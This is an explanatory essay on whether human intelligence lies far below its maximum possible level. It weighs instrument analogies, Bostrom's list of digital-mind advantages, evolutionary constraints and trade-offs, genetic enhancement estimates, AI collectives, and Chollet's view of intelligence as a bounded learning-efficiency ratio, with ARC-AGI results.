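# Is Human Intelligence Near the Ceiling? What the Comparison with Telescopes, Calculators and Storage Shows

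## The argument from instruments and the terms it uses

Human intelligence is the ability people use to reason, learn and solve problems of many kinds. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how close it comes to the best that any system could manage, and one common way into the question runs through quite ordinary machines. A telescope separates stars that the eye blurs into one point. A disk keeps a library's worth of text unchanged for years, and a pocket calculator multiplies large numbers before anyone could write them down. Some writers conclude from gaps like these that human intelligence, too, lies far below its maximum. In steps, this instrument argument runs as follows:

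1. Devices outperform unaided people by large factors at sensing, recall and calculation.
2. Those abilities and human intelligence come from one evolved body, which took shape under one set of constraints.
3. It would be a strange coincidence if those constraints had left the senses, memory and arithmetic far below their maximum and intelligence alone at the top.
4. So human intelligence is probably far below the maximum possible.

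The conclusion is probabilistic, and the word "far" in it needs separate support. Steps 1 to 3 give a reason to think that human intelligence falls short of the maximum, but they give a reason to think it falls far short only if the size of the gap carries over from one ability to another. The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* openly makes this transfer, arguing that machines far outperform people at arithmetic and that there is "no reason in principle" why they could not do the same at technology design or general reasoning "by a similar margin". This establishes that such a gap is possible. How likely it is depends on why intelligence should resemble arithmetic, and writers have given three different reasons.

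### Induction, common cause and components

The simplest form of the argument is plain induction. AISafety.info's *Human level is not the limit*, an introductory article on AI risk, opens with skyscrapers, bulldozers and airplanes, which are larger, stronger and faster than people, and goes on to machines that solve problems better than people. Each surpassed trait makes the next a little less surprising. But a search through the history of machines turns up only the traits that machines exceed. It leaves out healing a wound and growing from a single cell, because no engineer has matched the body at either. Height, force and speed also come in units, and a larger number means more of the same thing, which may not be true of intelligence.

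The common-cause version explains the list by saying that evolution's constraints limited every trait. AISafety.info says that evolution yields well-optimized systems but cannot plan ahead, and that humans are merely the first generally intelligent design that worked. *Plenty of Room Above Us* gives particular constraints: a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal, metabolism limits how many neurons a body can feed, and nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or slower, about one four-millionth of the speed available to a machine. This is a better argument than the induction because it gives a reason to expect a shortfall in intelligence before any machine has demonstrated one. But it also makes a factual claim that could be wrong, since constraints can limit some traits more than others. Early humans gained nothing from seeing the moons of Jupiter or multiplying ten-digit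 numbers, so natural selection put little pressure on either ability, whereas outwitting rivals may have been useful in every generation. Anyone who relies on the common cause has to show that a small skull and slow nerves limit intelligence roughly as much as they limit arithmetic.

The components version of the argument needs no analogy, because memory and speed are parts of intelligence. People can hold and relate only a few items in mind at once, a capacity psychologists call working memory. A problem that depends on the relations among twenty items at once is therefore out of reach, or solvable only by a slower route, so the limit on working memory also limits intelligence. This argument can fail in two ways. The device may exceed people at a different component, since a disk's capacity has little to do with how many ideas someone can hold in mind at once. Or improving one component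 may not improve intelligence as a whole. Medical Xpress (2011) quoted the psychologist Thomas Hills, who allowed that an enhancer might help with a specific task that calls for more memory or speed, but thought it wrong to expect better abilities "all across the board". Hills was talking about supplements to an otherwise unchanged brain, and a system with a different design throughout might not face the same trade-offs.

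### Intelligence and its neighbours

All three versions assume that a system can have more or less intelligence. The usual working definition is ability across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. *Plenty of Room Above Us* calls it "efficient cross-domain optimization", or reaching goals in many fields without wasting resources. The mathematician I. J. Good used a similar standard in 1965 when he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity.

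Knowledge, speed and power over the world are closely related to intelligence and easy to mistake for it. An encyclopedia contains more facts than any of its readers know, but it can't solve problems. A mind that had exactly the same thoughts as a person, a million times faster, would finish a million times sooner, but that doesn't settle whether it would ever find an answer the person could not. Power depends partly on resources, so even the best possible chess player cannot win with only a king.

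Even with those set aside, the definition leaves room for serious disagreement. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that people who agree that intelligence is real and important still don't agree on what it is. AI laboratories mostly measure capability, the share of a set of tasks that a system completes. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 for measuring learning efficiency instead, meaning how much skill at new tasks a system gains per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. A program that has studied a hundred million games of chess may beat every human player and still need thousands of times as many games as a child to reach a modest standard. The choice of measure matters for the instrument argument because people could be far below the ceiling in capability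 and much nearer to it in learning efficiency.

Ord raises a second difficulty, which gets less attention. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show how far apart they are. A chess player's Elo rating, for example, is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On the usual scale, a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program rated 3,600 is therefore less than a third above a champion rated 2,800 when measured in points, but a hundred times stronger when measured in odds. Both descriptions are correct, but "far above" fits only the comparison in odds.

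Whether a ceiling exists can depend on the choice of measure. As a machine makes fewer mistakes, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent and can go no higher, but the average time between its failures can grow without limit. Headroom, the distance between present human performance and a ceiling, is therefore meaningful only for a named measure.

### Which ceiling

"The maximum possible" in the argument's conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean the physical ceiling, the most intelligence that the laws of physics allow a system with a given amount of size, energy and time. Or it could mean the practical ceiling, the level beyond which more intelligence adds little success at real tasks or costs too much to build. The practical ceiling may be much lower. If a storm is chaotic enough, a forecaster at the physical limit of intelligence will predict it hardly any better than a very good forecaster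 does today, because neither has exact measurements.

Ord's paper is about AI systems that design their own successors. In many models this process runs to infinity, but in reality it has to level off somewhere, so Ord divides the matter more finely and lists six places where it might. The list is about machines, but the right-hand column gives rough counterparts in the human brain.

| Ceiling | What sets it for a machine, according to Ord | Counterpart in a human brain |
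|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | An optimal reasoner would still need experiments, could lose unbalanced games and might face intractable predictions | The same limits |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it is slow | The energy in food and the volume of a skull |
| Hardware paradigm | The best silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits | Neurons and nerve fibres |
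| Algorithmic paradigm | The best neural network may make poor use of its computing power | The brain's own way of learning |
| Training data | Many subjects leave few records, above all those that people cannot put into words | The experience of one lifetime |
| Earlier limits | Limitations in the first system may stall all later improvement | The ape brain from which human evolution started |

Evolution may well have brought the brain close to the best that neurons can do. If so, people are near the ceiling of their hardware paradigm but far below the physical ceiling, and two writers who seem to contradict each other about human headroom may both be right. The same table also undercuts a common exaggeration about AI. Ord complains that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume that the process stops only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the result as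 omniscient or perfectly rational. A high physical ceiling does not determine where a particular line of machines will stall. AISafety.info, which expects machines to far outperform people, also says that they would not be infinitely intelligent or able to solve every problem.

### One person, many people, people with tools

Good compared his machine with a single clever person. A laboratory or a scientific tradition is a harder standard, because it solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, and a machine might exceed every individual while falling short of the group. *Is there a ceiling on what our brains can understand?*, a Wait But Why blog post, argues that numbers and time can take a species only so far. It imagines a band of chimpanzees who live for a million years with the best human teachers and still never learn enough quantum mechanics to build a particle accelerator.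 The post infers that people must also have a ceiling, since they are another ape-like species partway up the same scale of intelligence.

The physicist David Deutsch, whom Wait But Why cites for the opposing view, thinks that humans crossed a threshold when their brains became general computers, and that a person with enough time could understand anything that can be explained. If Deutsch is right, a machine could still think faster than people and hold more in memory, but it could not understand anything that people could not eventually understand. The chimpanzee example does not settle this, because it shows that chimpanzees have a ceiling, while the dispute is over whether humans differ from them in kind.

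Tools complicate the comparison further because Step 1 of the argument compares devices with unaided people, while astronomers use telescopes. Philosophers of science have debated a version of this problem for decades. Bas van Fraassen restricts observation to the unaided senses. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because a person close enough could see them, but he doesn't count microbes. Scientific realists reply that a microscope widens what people can see. Toon (2014), in *Empiricism for cyborgs*, supports the realists with an idea from Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Clark and Chalmers propose that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count as thinking outside it. Toon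 applies this principle to sight, arguing that a Martian with a microscope built into its head would clearly see microbes, and that a biologist using a microscope differs only in where the lenses are.

Critics of the notebook example answer that biological memory differs in its details. For example, people remember a phrase better when they made it up themselves, and a notebook shows no such effect. But the example still shows that the instrument argument depends on whether external tools of thought count as part of the thinker. If notebooks, calculators, databases and software do count, a calculator is no longer evidence that humans fall short in arithmetic. The argument then applies only to unaided brains, and a claim about people as they actually work requires comparing a machine with a person who has these tools.

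### From Bacon to Humphreys

For most of its history, the comparison between instruments and minds served to recommend tools. In *The new Organon* (1620), Bacon wrote that instruments are "as much wanted for the understanding as for the hand". He observed in the preface that builders would have achieved very little with bare hands and that thinkers had been working without tools too, so the mind's work should proceed "as if by machinery". The machinery he meant was a method of inquiry. He expected rather little from devices that sharpen the senses and much more from well-chosen experiments.

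In the preface to *Micrographia*, his 1665 book of microscope drawings, Robert Hooke described the human senses as outdone by those of other animals and "far short of the perfection they seem capable of". He wrote that memory loses what deserves keeping and buries the rest, and that reason inherits the faults of both because it builds on them. This is an early form of the components version of the argument. Hooke also extrapolated that future aids to the eye might exceed the existing ones by as much as those exceeded the naked eye. He made no such forecast for reason, whose repair he called "the most hazardous Enterprize", and the remedy he offered was care, with strict comparison and slow judgment. His standard also differed from the modern one, since he hoped to recover a perfection that mankind had lost through its own fault.

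Leibniz came closer to a claim about reasoning itself. In a preface of 1678–79 to a planned symbolic language, he proposed to give every notion a characteristic number, so that people could settle disputes by calculation. The language would be a tool "as far superior to microscopes or telescopes as reason is to vision". He thought a few chosen people could finish it in five years. He never completed it to his satisfaction, so his comparison was a prediction about a tool that nobody had built.

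Bacon, Hooke and Leibniz wrote about instruments that people use. The machine Good described in 1965 designs better machines without a human user, and human intelligence falls behind. This change turns an argument for better tools into one about headroom above human intelligence. The older idea that instruments extend human abilities also continued. In *Technology as Extension of Human Faculties*, Brey (2000) traced it through the writings of Ernst Kapp, Marshall McLuhan and David Rothenberg. In *Extending Ourselves*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2004) applied it to computing. He argued that computer simulation enlarges the human ability to model the world mathematically, much as scientific instruments had enlarged human access to the world.

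By 2011, Humphreys was claiming more than extension. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts that he described computational methods that "push humans away from the centre" of the production of knowledge, as instruments had already done for perception. *Computer simulations in science and engineering* (2019) quotes his stronger phrase, "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities". This superiority is in representing and computing, where a simulation can solve models that no person could solve by hand. It does not yet amount to superiority across many kinds of problem. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* objects that Humphreys never says what the human perspective consists of, although the machine's is supposed to replace it.

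## The case that human intelligence is far below the ceiling

Besides citing telescopes and calculators, writers who hold this view usually compare the brain with a computer part by part, then ask how good a design evolution could have found. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it in full. Bostrom first notes that fairly minor differences in brain volume and wiring between people and chimpanzees make an enormous difference to what each can do, so he expects the much greater changes open to engineers to matter even more. He then lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and then five in software. The right-hand column below sorts them by what each would improve.

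| Advantage | Why Bostrom expects machines to lead | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of computational elements | Neurons fire far more slowly than transistors switch | Speed |
| Internal communication speed | Faster signals let a much larger system work as one mind | Speed, and through it size |
| Number of computational elements | Skulls and metabolism cap the number of neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse | Size |
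| Storage capacity | Machines can have larger working memories and larger long-term ones | Storage, perhaps quality |
| Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Transistors err less and do not tire, and engineers can add sensors | Working time and data |
| Editability | Experimenters can change one setting and test the result | Quality, indirectly |
| Duplicability | A copy starts with everything the original has learned | Copying |
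| Goal coordination | Copies with one aim avoid the conflicts of human groups | Copying |
| Memory sharing | Copies can exchange what each has learned | Copying and storage |
| New modules, modalities and algorithms | A machine could have dedicated circuits for engineering, as people have for vision | Quality |

Seven of the ten would give a machine more time, more room or more copies, which would not necessarily produce better ideas. But Bostrom suggests two ways that more quantity could lead to better quality. The first is faster sequential processing. A brain can perform perhaps a hundred sequential steps per second, and many useful algorithms cannot be split into parts that run in parallel, so a faster machine could use methods that brains can hardly use. The second is a larger working memory, as in the components version of the instrument argument.

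The last entry is better supported because its evidence comes from the human brain itself. Seeing feels effortless even though it takes a massive amount of computation, while a textbook geometry problem feels hard. Bostrom's explanation is that people have dedicated neural machinery for vision, and seemingly for language and social life, but use clumsy general-purpose thinking for engineering, programming and business strategy. If he is right, even brain tissue could do much better at those subjects than people do.

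Luke Muehlhauser's *Plenty of Room Above Us* goes further on quality, arguing that human brains don't form beliefs in anything like an optimal way and that engineers can build machines from the ground up on approximations to an ideal reasoner. He called this approach a leading paradigm already. That part has aged badly, because the strongest systems of 2026 are large neural networks that learn much of what they know from human text, and nobody designed their reasoning to be optimal. He also expected machines to inspect and edit their own thinking. AISafety.info concedes that this is difficult with current networks because people find their workings hard to interpret, though some kinds of self-modification don't require understanding those workings. Its own list, which follows the comparison with skyscrapers, bulldozers and airplanes, puts more emphasis on numbers and stamina, and ends with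 thousands or millions of supergeniuses who never rest and share information instantly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin with speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They estimate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand consecutive transistor operations to reproduce one firing of a neuron. They add that small advantages have often been enough for dominance, as with the Spanish conquistadors, who, they note, had much the same brains as the people they conquered. They infer that a real difference in intelligence would count for even more, but the example could equally mean that dominance depends mostly on technology and circumstance.

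In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky informally ranked the advantages one kind of mind could have over another as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality", where quantity is the number of minds. Speed should beat quantity because a fast processor can imitate many slow ones running in parallel, but the reverse is not always possible. The evidence on size is thin, since brain volume correlates with general intelligence at only about 0.3 across people, and childhood nutrition may account for part of that. For quality, he points to computer chess, where new software on a ten-year-old machine beats ten-year-old software on a new one, and notes that no number of chimpanzees could match one person's intellectual output. If this ranking is right, copying is both the most certain advantage on Bostrom's list and the least important.

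### The timing argument

A list of advantages shows how a machine might exceed a brain, but it doesn't locate people on the scale. For that Bostrom has another argument. In a line that Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* reproduces, he calls humans "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a niche they filled because they got there first. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

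1. The intelligence of human ancestors rose slowly, over millions of years.
2. Starting a technological civilization takes some minimum of intelligence, and no earlier species had it.
3. Once a species had it, farming, cities and industry followed too quickly for evolution to add much more.
4. So people today stand only slightly above the minimum.
5. Nothing ties the minimum for starting a civilization to the maximum possible, so people are probably not near the maximum.

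Step 3 is the weakest. Hominid brains stopped growing at least 100,000 years ago, but farming began only about 10,000 years ago, independently in several regions soon after the last ice age ended. This suggests that brains were good enough long before then and that something else delayed farming, perhaps the climate or the slow build-up of population and technique. A defender of the argument can reply that 90,000 years is short by evolutionary standards, but it is also more than three thousand human generations. If greater intelligence was available and useful throughout that time, natural selection should have produced some increase.

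The timing argument needs a further premise, that intelligence was still rising when civilization began or could have risen further. A lineage whose intelligence had levelled off would leave the same record, with brains that stayed much the same for a long time before farming began. Without the further premise, humans could be both the stupidest species capable of civilization and the cleverest their biology allowed, if those two levels were close together.

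Even with the premise, the argument concerns what evolution could have made out of neurons, and it gives no distance to the physical ceiling.

### What evolution could not build

Whether intelligence could have risen further depends on what stopped it. The usual candidates are the size of the birth canal, the energy neurons need, the slowness of nerve signals and the fact that evolution can't select for future benefits.

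The birth canal is the most familiar of these and perhaps the least secure. An essay in Inference, a review of the sciences, questions whether brain size tracks intelligence at all. Some whale brains are at least seven times as large as human ones, birds and shrews have larger brains relative to their bodies, and Neanderthals had the largest brains of any hominid. Comparisons between species are a poor guide, since large bodies come with large brains regardless of intelligence. But the correlation of 0.3 among humans also suggests a weak link, because brain volume accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in intelligence between people. A wider birth canal alone might not have made humans much more intelligent.

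In *New report*, his summary of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky instead takes the growth of hominid brains in the fossil record as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more valuable, presumably because its wiring was improving. If so, better wiring drove the growth in size, and the room for improvement may also be mostly in the wiring. The remaining physical constraints are easier to accept. For example, slow signals limit how large a brain can grow before its distant parts fall out of sync.

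Evolution's inability to plan ahead may be the most important of the four. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, the physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) explains that sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. A set of variants that helps only when all of them are present therefore tends to break up before children can inherit it, unless both parents carry the whole set. As a result, selection works mainly by making independently useful variants more common. A redesign that needs many changes at once takes exponentially longer, whereas an engineer can make all the changes together. This is a good reason to think that better designs exist than evolution ever reached, though it doesn't show how much better they are.

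### Trade-offs

If a minor chemical change can improve memory, natural selection has had plenty of time to make it. Extra copies of one receptor in the hippocampus seem to strengthen memory in mice, yet biologists know of no natural population that has them. In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why people aren't smarter already. They answered that having more of a mental ability is often worse, either for the task at hand or for something else.

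More attention can make performance worse within a single task. Suppose someone works on one goal for *t* seconds, gains F(*t*) with diminishing returns, and then loses *T* seconds switching to another goal. The average gain per second is F(*t*)/(*t* + *T*), which peaks when one more second on the current goal would add no more than that average. With Hills and Hertwig's example values, F(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and *T* = 5, the best time to switch is after about three seconds, and a person who persists for ten seconds gains over a third less per second. Drug trials are consistent with this model. In one, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped low scorers on a word-association task and made high scorers worse.

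A gain in one ability can also weaken a different one. Hills and Hertwig cite Solomon Shereshevskii, a man with a seemingly limitless memory who complained that he could not remember faces, because every change of expression made a face look different to him. A large working memory helps on many tests, but people who have one often fail to notice their own name in a conversation they have been told to ignore. Once evolution has reached the best compromise between two abilities, a small further gain in one brings a larger loss in the other.

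Defenders of the far-below view reply that such trade-offs come from having a biological body. Hills and Hertwig start with the female pelvis, whose best shape for walking differs from its best shape for giving birth, and a machine has no such problem. People also no longer face every trade-off their ancestors did. A modern adult would need roughly 400 more kilocalories a day to power a second brain. Needing that much extra food might once have meant starvation, but now a large sandwich would supply it.

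The reply works less well for attention. The curve comes from diminishing returns and switching costs, and any machine that pursues one goal at a time would face both. But the curve only determines the best moment to switch. A faster learner gains more at every point along it, and a system that runs in many copies can pursue several goals without switching. Hills and Hertwig consider an all-round "supermind" possible, though extremely unlikely on evolutionary grounds, and they don't claim that the human mind is optimal.

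Readers of AISafety.info had a similar argument about character. The article says developers could optimize a machine's courage and determination along with its intelligence. One reader objected that caution matters as much as courage, and that any gain in one is a loss in the other. Another replied that a machine might improve on people in both, which is plausible if people are often brave or cautious at the wrong times.

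### What differences between people suggest

Some people are much more intelligent than others, and part of the difference is genetic. Hsu asks how intelligent a person would be with every favourable variant that already exists in the population. He treats intelligence as the sum of many small genetic effects, which fits the finding that relatives' IQs correlate roughly in line with the genes they share. If *N* variants matter, one standard deviation of intelligence, or 15 IQ points, corresponds to about √*N* extra favourable variants. Hsu puts *N* at about 10,000, so √*N* is 100. The mathematician John von Neumann, at perhaps six standard deviations above average, would have had some 600 extra. A person with all of them would be about 100 standard deviations above average. In his Nautilus article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu equated this with an IQ on the order of 1,000, "if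 the scale were to continue to have meaning".

Animal and plant breeders have achieved changes on something like this scale. In Hsu's main example, maize, more than a hundred generations of selection produced a gap in oil content between the high and low strains of about 32 times the original standard deviation, and the high strain's oil content was still rising. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month and farm chickens almost one a day, a rate that probably no wild chicken ever reached.

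The estimate of 100 standard deviations is much less certain than the maize evidence. Hsu derived the number of variants from a sample in which he looked for a signal of about 40 genetic differences per standard deviation, but he could reduce the background noise only to between 50 and 100. He also simplified the calculation by ignoring how rare most of the variants are, and his own example gives a smaller answer. In that example, an average person carries 1,000 rare harmful variants, and a person three standard deviations above average carries 900. Each standard deviation therefore corresponds to about 33 variants, so someone with none would be about 30 standard deviations above average. That is still five times as far above average as von Neumann. But almost everyone in the example carries between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants, and nobody has observed whether effects that simply add up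 within that range would still do so as the number of variants fell to zero.

The biologist PZ Myers rejected the whole extrapolation. In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016), he objected that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. He also compared Hsu to a novice car designer who cares only about speed, discovers that nearly every component affects it, and decides to adjust every component for speed. Like genes, those components have other functions. *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016), a Slate Star Codex blog post, quotes this analogy and counters it with the idea that some people carry fewer harmful mutations and do better on many traits at once.

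Changing the variants should do no harm elsewhere if they are faults, but it might if they are well-adjusted settings. Some evidence suggests they are faults. *The first ever genetic analysis of people with extremely high intelligence* (Francis Crick Institute, 2015) reported that where the highly intelligent group differed from the comparison group, it had fewer of the rare variants. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay, makes the more ambitious claim that 300 edits could give a person a stronger predisposition towards genius than anyone who has ever lived. In a comment on the essay, a reader warns that if genes adjust settings in the brain, each edit may go in the right direction while all of them together overshoot the best value.

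Choosing among embryos requires less extrapolation, because every embryo lies within the ordinary range of siblings. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among siblings, which gives the 11.5-point gain that *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reports from their table. Later estimates are lower. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which uses genetic data from 2016 and 2017, puts the upper bound at 9 points. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates 6 points, because the genetic variants that researchers can measure explain only about 14 per cent of IQ differences within families. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice in a month, the two scores differ by 8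 points on average. Adding more embryos helps very little. In Gusev's parallel calculation for schooling, it would take a thousand embryos to double the gain from ten.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. They saw more potential in turning stem cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, combining these into new embryos, and selecting again. *Iterated embryo selection* puts the theoretical gain from repeating this process at several standard deviations. That would probably produce people more intelligent than anyone alive, but with each cycle the embryos become less like the population in which researchers measured the genetic effects.

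This evidence suggests that human biology probably has some room above the most intelligent people so far, since nobody has had more than a fraction of the possible genetic advantage, but how much room is guesswork. A contributor to an Econlib discussion makes the case without genetics, arguing that human intelligence varies with brain size and with the number of neurons devoted to particular tasks. Ten times as many neurons would be well outside the human range. No human could carry a brain that large, but skull size doesn't limit machines.

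### Collectives of machines

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most recent full statement of the view that human intelligence is far below the ceiling. Genewein and colleagues doubt that machines will stop improving around the human level, at least if one counts what groups of AI systems can do together. They would call a system superintelligent only if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and did so perhaps ten times faster.

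One reason Genewein and colleagues give is that programs can have advantages much like those Bostrom lists: faster input and output, faster thinking, larger working memory, freedom to move between computers, exact copying and shared experience. They stress that each of these grows with computing power, while a brain stays as it is. They also estimate how fast effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, might grow. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and software efficiency by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. People also benefit from faster computers, but less than the programs that run on them do.

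Suppose developers build one AI system as capable as a median human. With enough computing power, they can run millions or billions of copies, each orders of magnitude faster than the first. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that such a population would amount to superintelligence, even if every member stayed at the human level. They also expect it to organize itself better than people do. Human organizations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to everyone, but an AI chief executive could talk to each employee directly.

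They also give a theoretical reason. On the formal measure of intelligence they adopt, scores continue above the human level towards that of an ideal learner, and they know of no fundamental barrier along the way. However, they call the arguments that current methods could be pushed that far incomplete and inconclusive.

The argument from numbers is strong as a claim about output. It is weaker as a claim about intelligence because it relies on quantity, which Yudkowsky ranked last, although the extra speed of each copy partly makes up for this. It also assumes that a million copies of one mind can do what a million different people do. Human groups benefit from dividing the work and from the variety of their members, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether near-identical copies would get the second benefit. They also cite N. Lawrence's suggestion that the narrowness of human communication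 may be useful. Because people can take in and pass on so little, they have to form compact, abstract models of the world, which a machine that can absorb everything might never need to do.

Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns or limits on computing power to determine where progress stops, and they see nothing about the human level that would stop it there. They allow that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade, and that could happen at any level, including one close to the human.

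## The case that human intelligence is already near an optimum

In posts from March 2026, quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, François Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Writers who expect a distant ceiling instead treat it as something a system can keep adding to. Because Chollet thinks intelligence is bounded, predictions of an AI with an IQ of 10,000 make no sense to him. He compared raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than "making the tower taller", since more polishing hardly changes a ball that is already nearly spherical. He granted that smart individuals are not quite at the bound. He also expected machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he counted these as separate from intelligence and mostly available to people through external tools.

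### A ratio with a bound

A telescope mirror twice as wide collects four times as much light, and a still wider one collects more. But no mirror can reflect more than 100 per cent of the light that reaches it. A fresh aluminium coating already reflects about 90 per cent, so a perfect coating would deliver only about a ninth more. In Chollet's view, intelligence resembles the coating's reflectivity, and the instrument argument wrongly compares it with the mirror's width.

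This is also a reply to the common-cause version of the argument. A small mirror can be as reflective as a large one. Similarly, a small skull and slow nerves could limit how much a person thinks in a day without making them bad at learning from each piece of evidence.

But intelligence could have an upper bound and humans could still be far below it. A steam engine's efficiency is also bounded, and the first ones turned only about one per cent of the heat in their coal into work. Even if humans are close to the bound, whether the remaining shortfall matters depends on the task. Noahpinion mentions, while making a different point, the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chip factories. If one of them were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. An ordinary mirror looks smooth but would be useless for the job.

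The definition behind the ratio comes from Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He objected to the habit of judging AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. Skill at chess is a fair sign of intelligence in a person, since nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that also serve elsewhere. A chess program may have no such abilities. Hence his preference for learning efficiency, which Palermo (2021) describes as depending on the range of tasks, the learner's prior knowledge and experience, and how hard it is to generalize from them. In simplified form, a learner's score on one task is

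skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. Generalization difficulty is high when the training examples give away little of the solution, so a learner gets little credit for repeating what it has already seen.

Suppose Anna and Ben both learn an unfamiliar card game until they win 80 per cent of their matches against the same opponent. Each then has a skill of 0.8, and we can set the generalization difficulty at 0.5 for both. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but Anna needs 30 units of practice and Ben needs 390. Anna's score is (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.01, and Ben's is (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (10 + 390), or 0.001, so by this measure Anna is ten times as intelligent although they play equally well. If Ben had read a strategy book worth 360 units before he started, he would have needed only 30 units of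 practice, but his score would have been the same because the book counts as prior knowledge.

The score has an upper limit because any learner needs some minimum amount of information to find the winning strategy. If that minimum is 20 units, the highest possible score is 0.4 ÷ 20, or 0.02. Anna could then at most double her score, and Ben could improve his at most twentyfold.

Chollet said only that smart individuals are close to the bound, and an example with invented numbers shows a difficulty for him. Suppose that a gifted student and a typical student each start with 10 units of knowledge, and that they master the same subject after 30 and 90 units of practice. The typical student's ratio of skill to knowledge plus practice is then 40 per cent of the gifted student's, and so at most 40 per cent of the best possible. The more people differ in how efficiently they learn, the further most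 of them must be from the optimum, even if the most gifted are close to it.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI). It is designed to make differences in prior knowledge irrelevant, so that scores reflect learning. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, based only on very basic ideas such as symmetry and the persistence of objects. People need about 30 seconds on average for one of these puzzles, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests. They need about 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle, which also uses grids but often combines several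 rules.

Version 3 replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to discover even the goal. The designers checked that a million random moves would not win any level beyond the introductory one. A machine's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who are also new to the game.

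For several years the results seemed to support Chollet. Ordinary people could solve the puzzles without training, while models trained on far more text than anyone has read could not. When version 3 appeared in March 2026, the highest model score that The Decoder reported was 0.37 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The table compares early results with the best scores that ARC Prize listed in November 2026.

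| Version | Human results | Early machine result | Best machine result, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20%, winner of a 2020 contest | 98.5% |
| 2 (March 2025) | At least two people solved every puzzle | 37.6%, best commercial model in December 2025 | 95.8% |
| 3 (March 2026) | At least two people won every game | 0.37%, at launch | 100% |

The human results are less impressive than they look. The two testers in the top row, from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), were not a random sample. In an independent study cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, 1,729 online workers averaged 64 per cent on version 1's public evaluation puzzles. For version 3, "100 per cent" means that each game had at least one winner. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 458 members of the public who played in 90-minute sessions,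 for about $130 plus $5 per game won. It reports 145 wins in 342 attempts at the 25 public games, a success rate of 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game won it, but only two of the fourteen who tried the hardest did. People often fail at games that others can win, so they are not all close to an optimum.

The machines' near-zero scores at launch were misleading too. As The Decoder pointed out, the test scored people and machines on different scales. The scoring formula squares a machine's efficiency, so a model that won every level with ten times as many moves as the human baseline would have scored 1 per cent. The baseline was also the second-best human player on each level. ARC Prize later replaced it with the median player, but this raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

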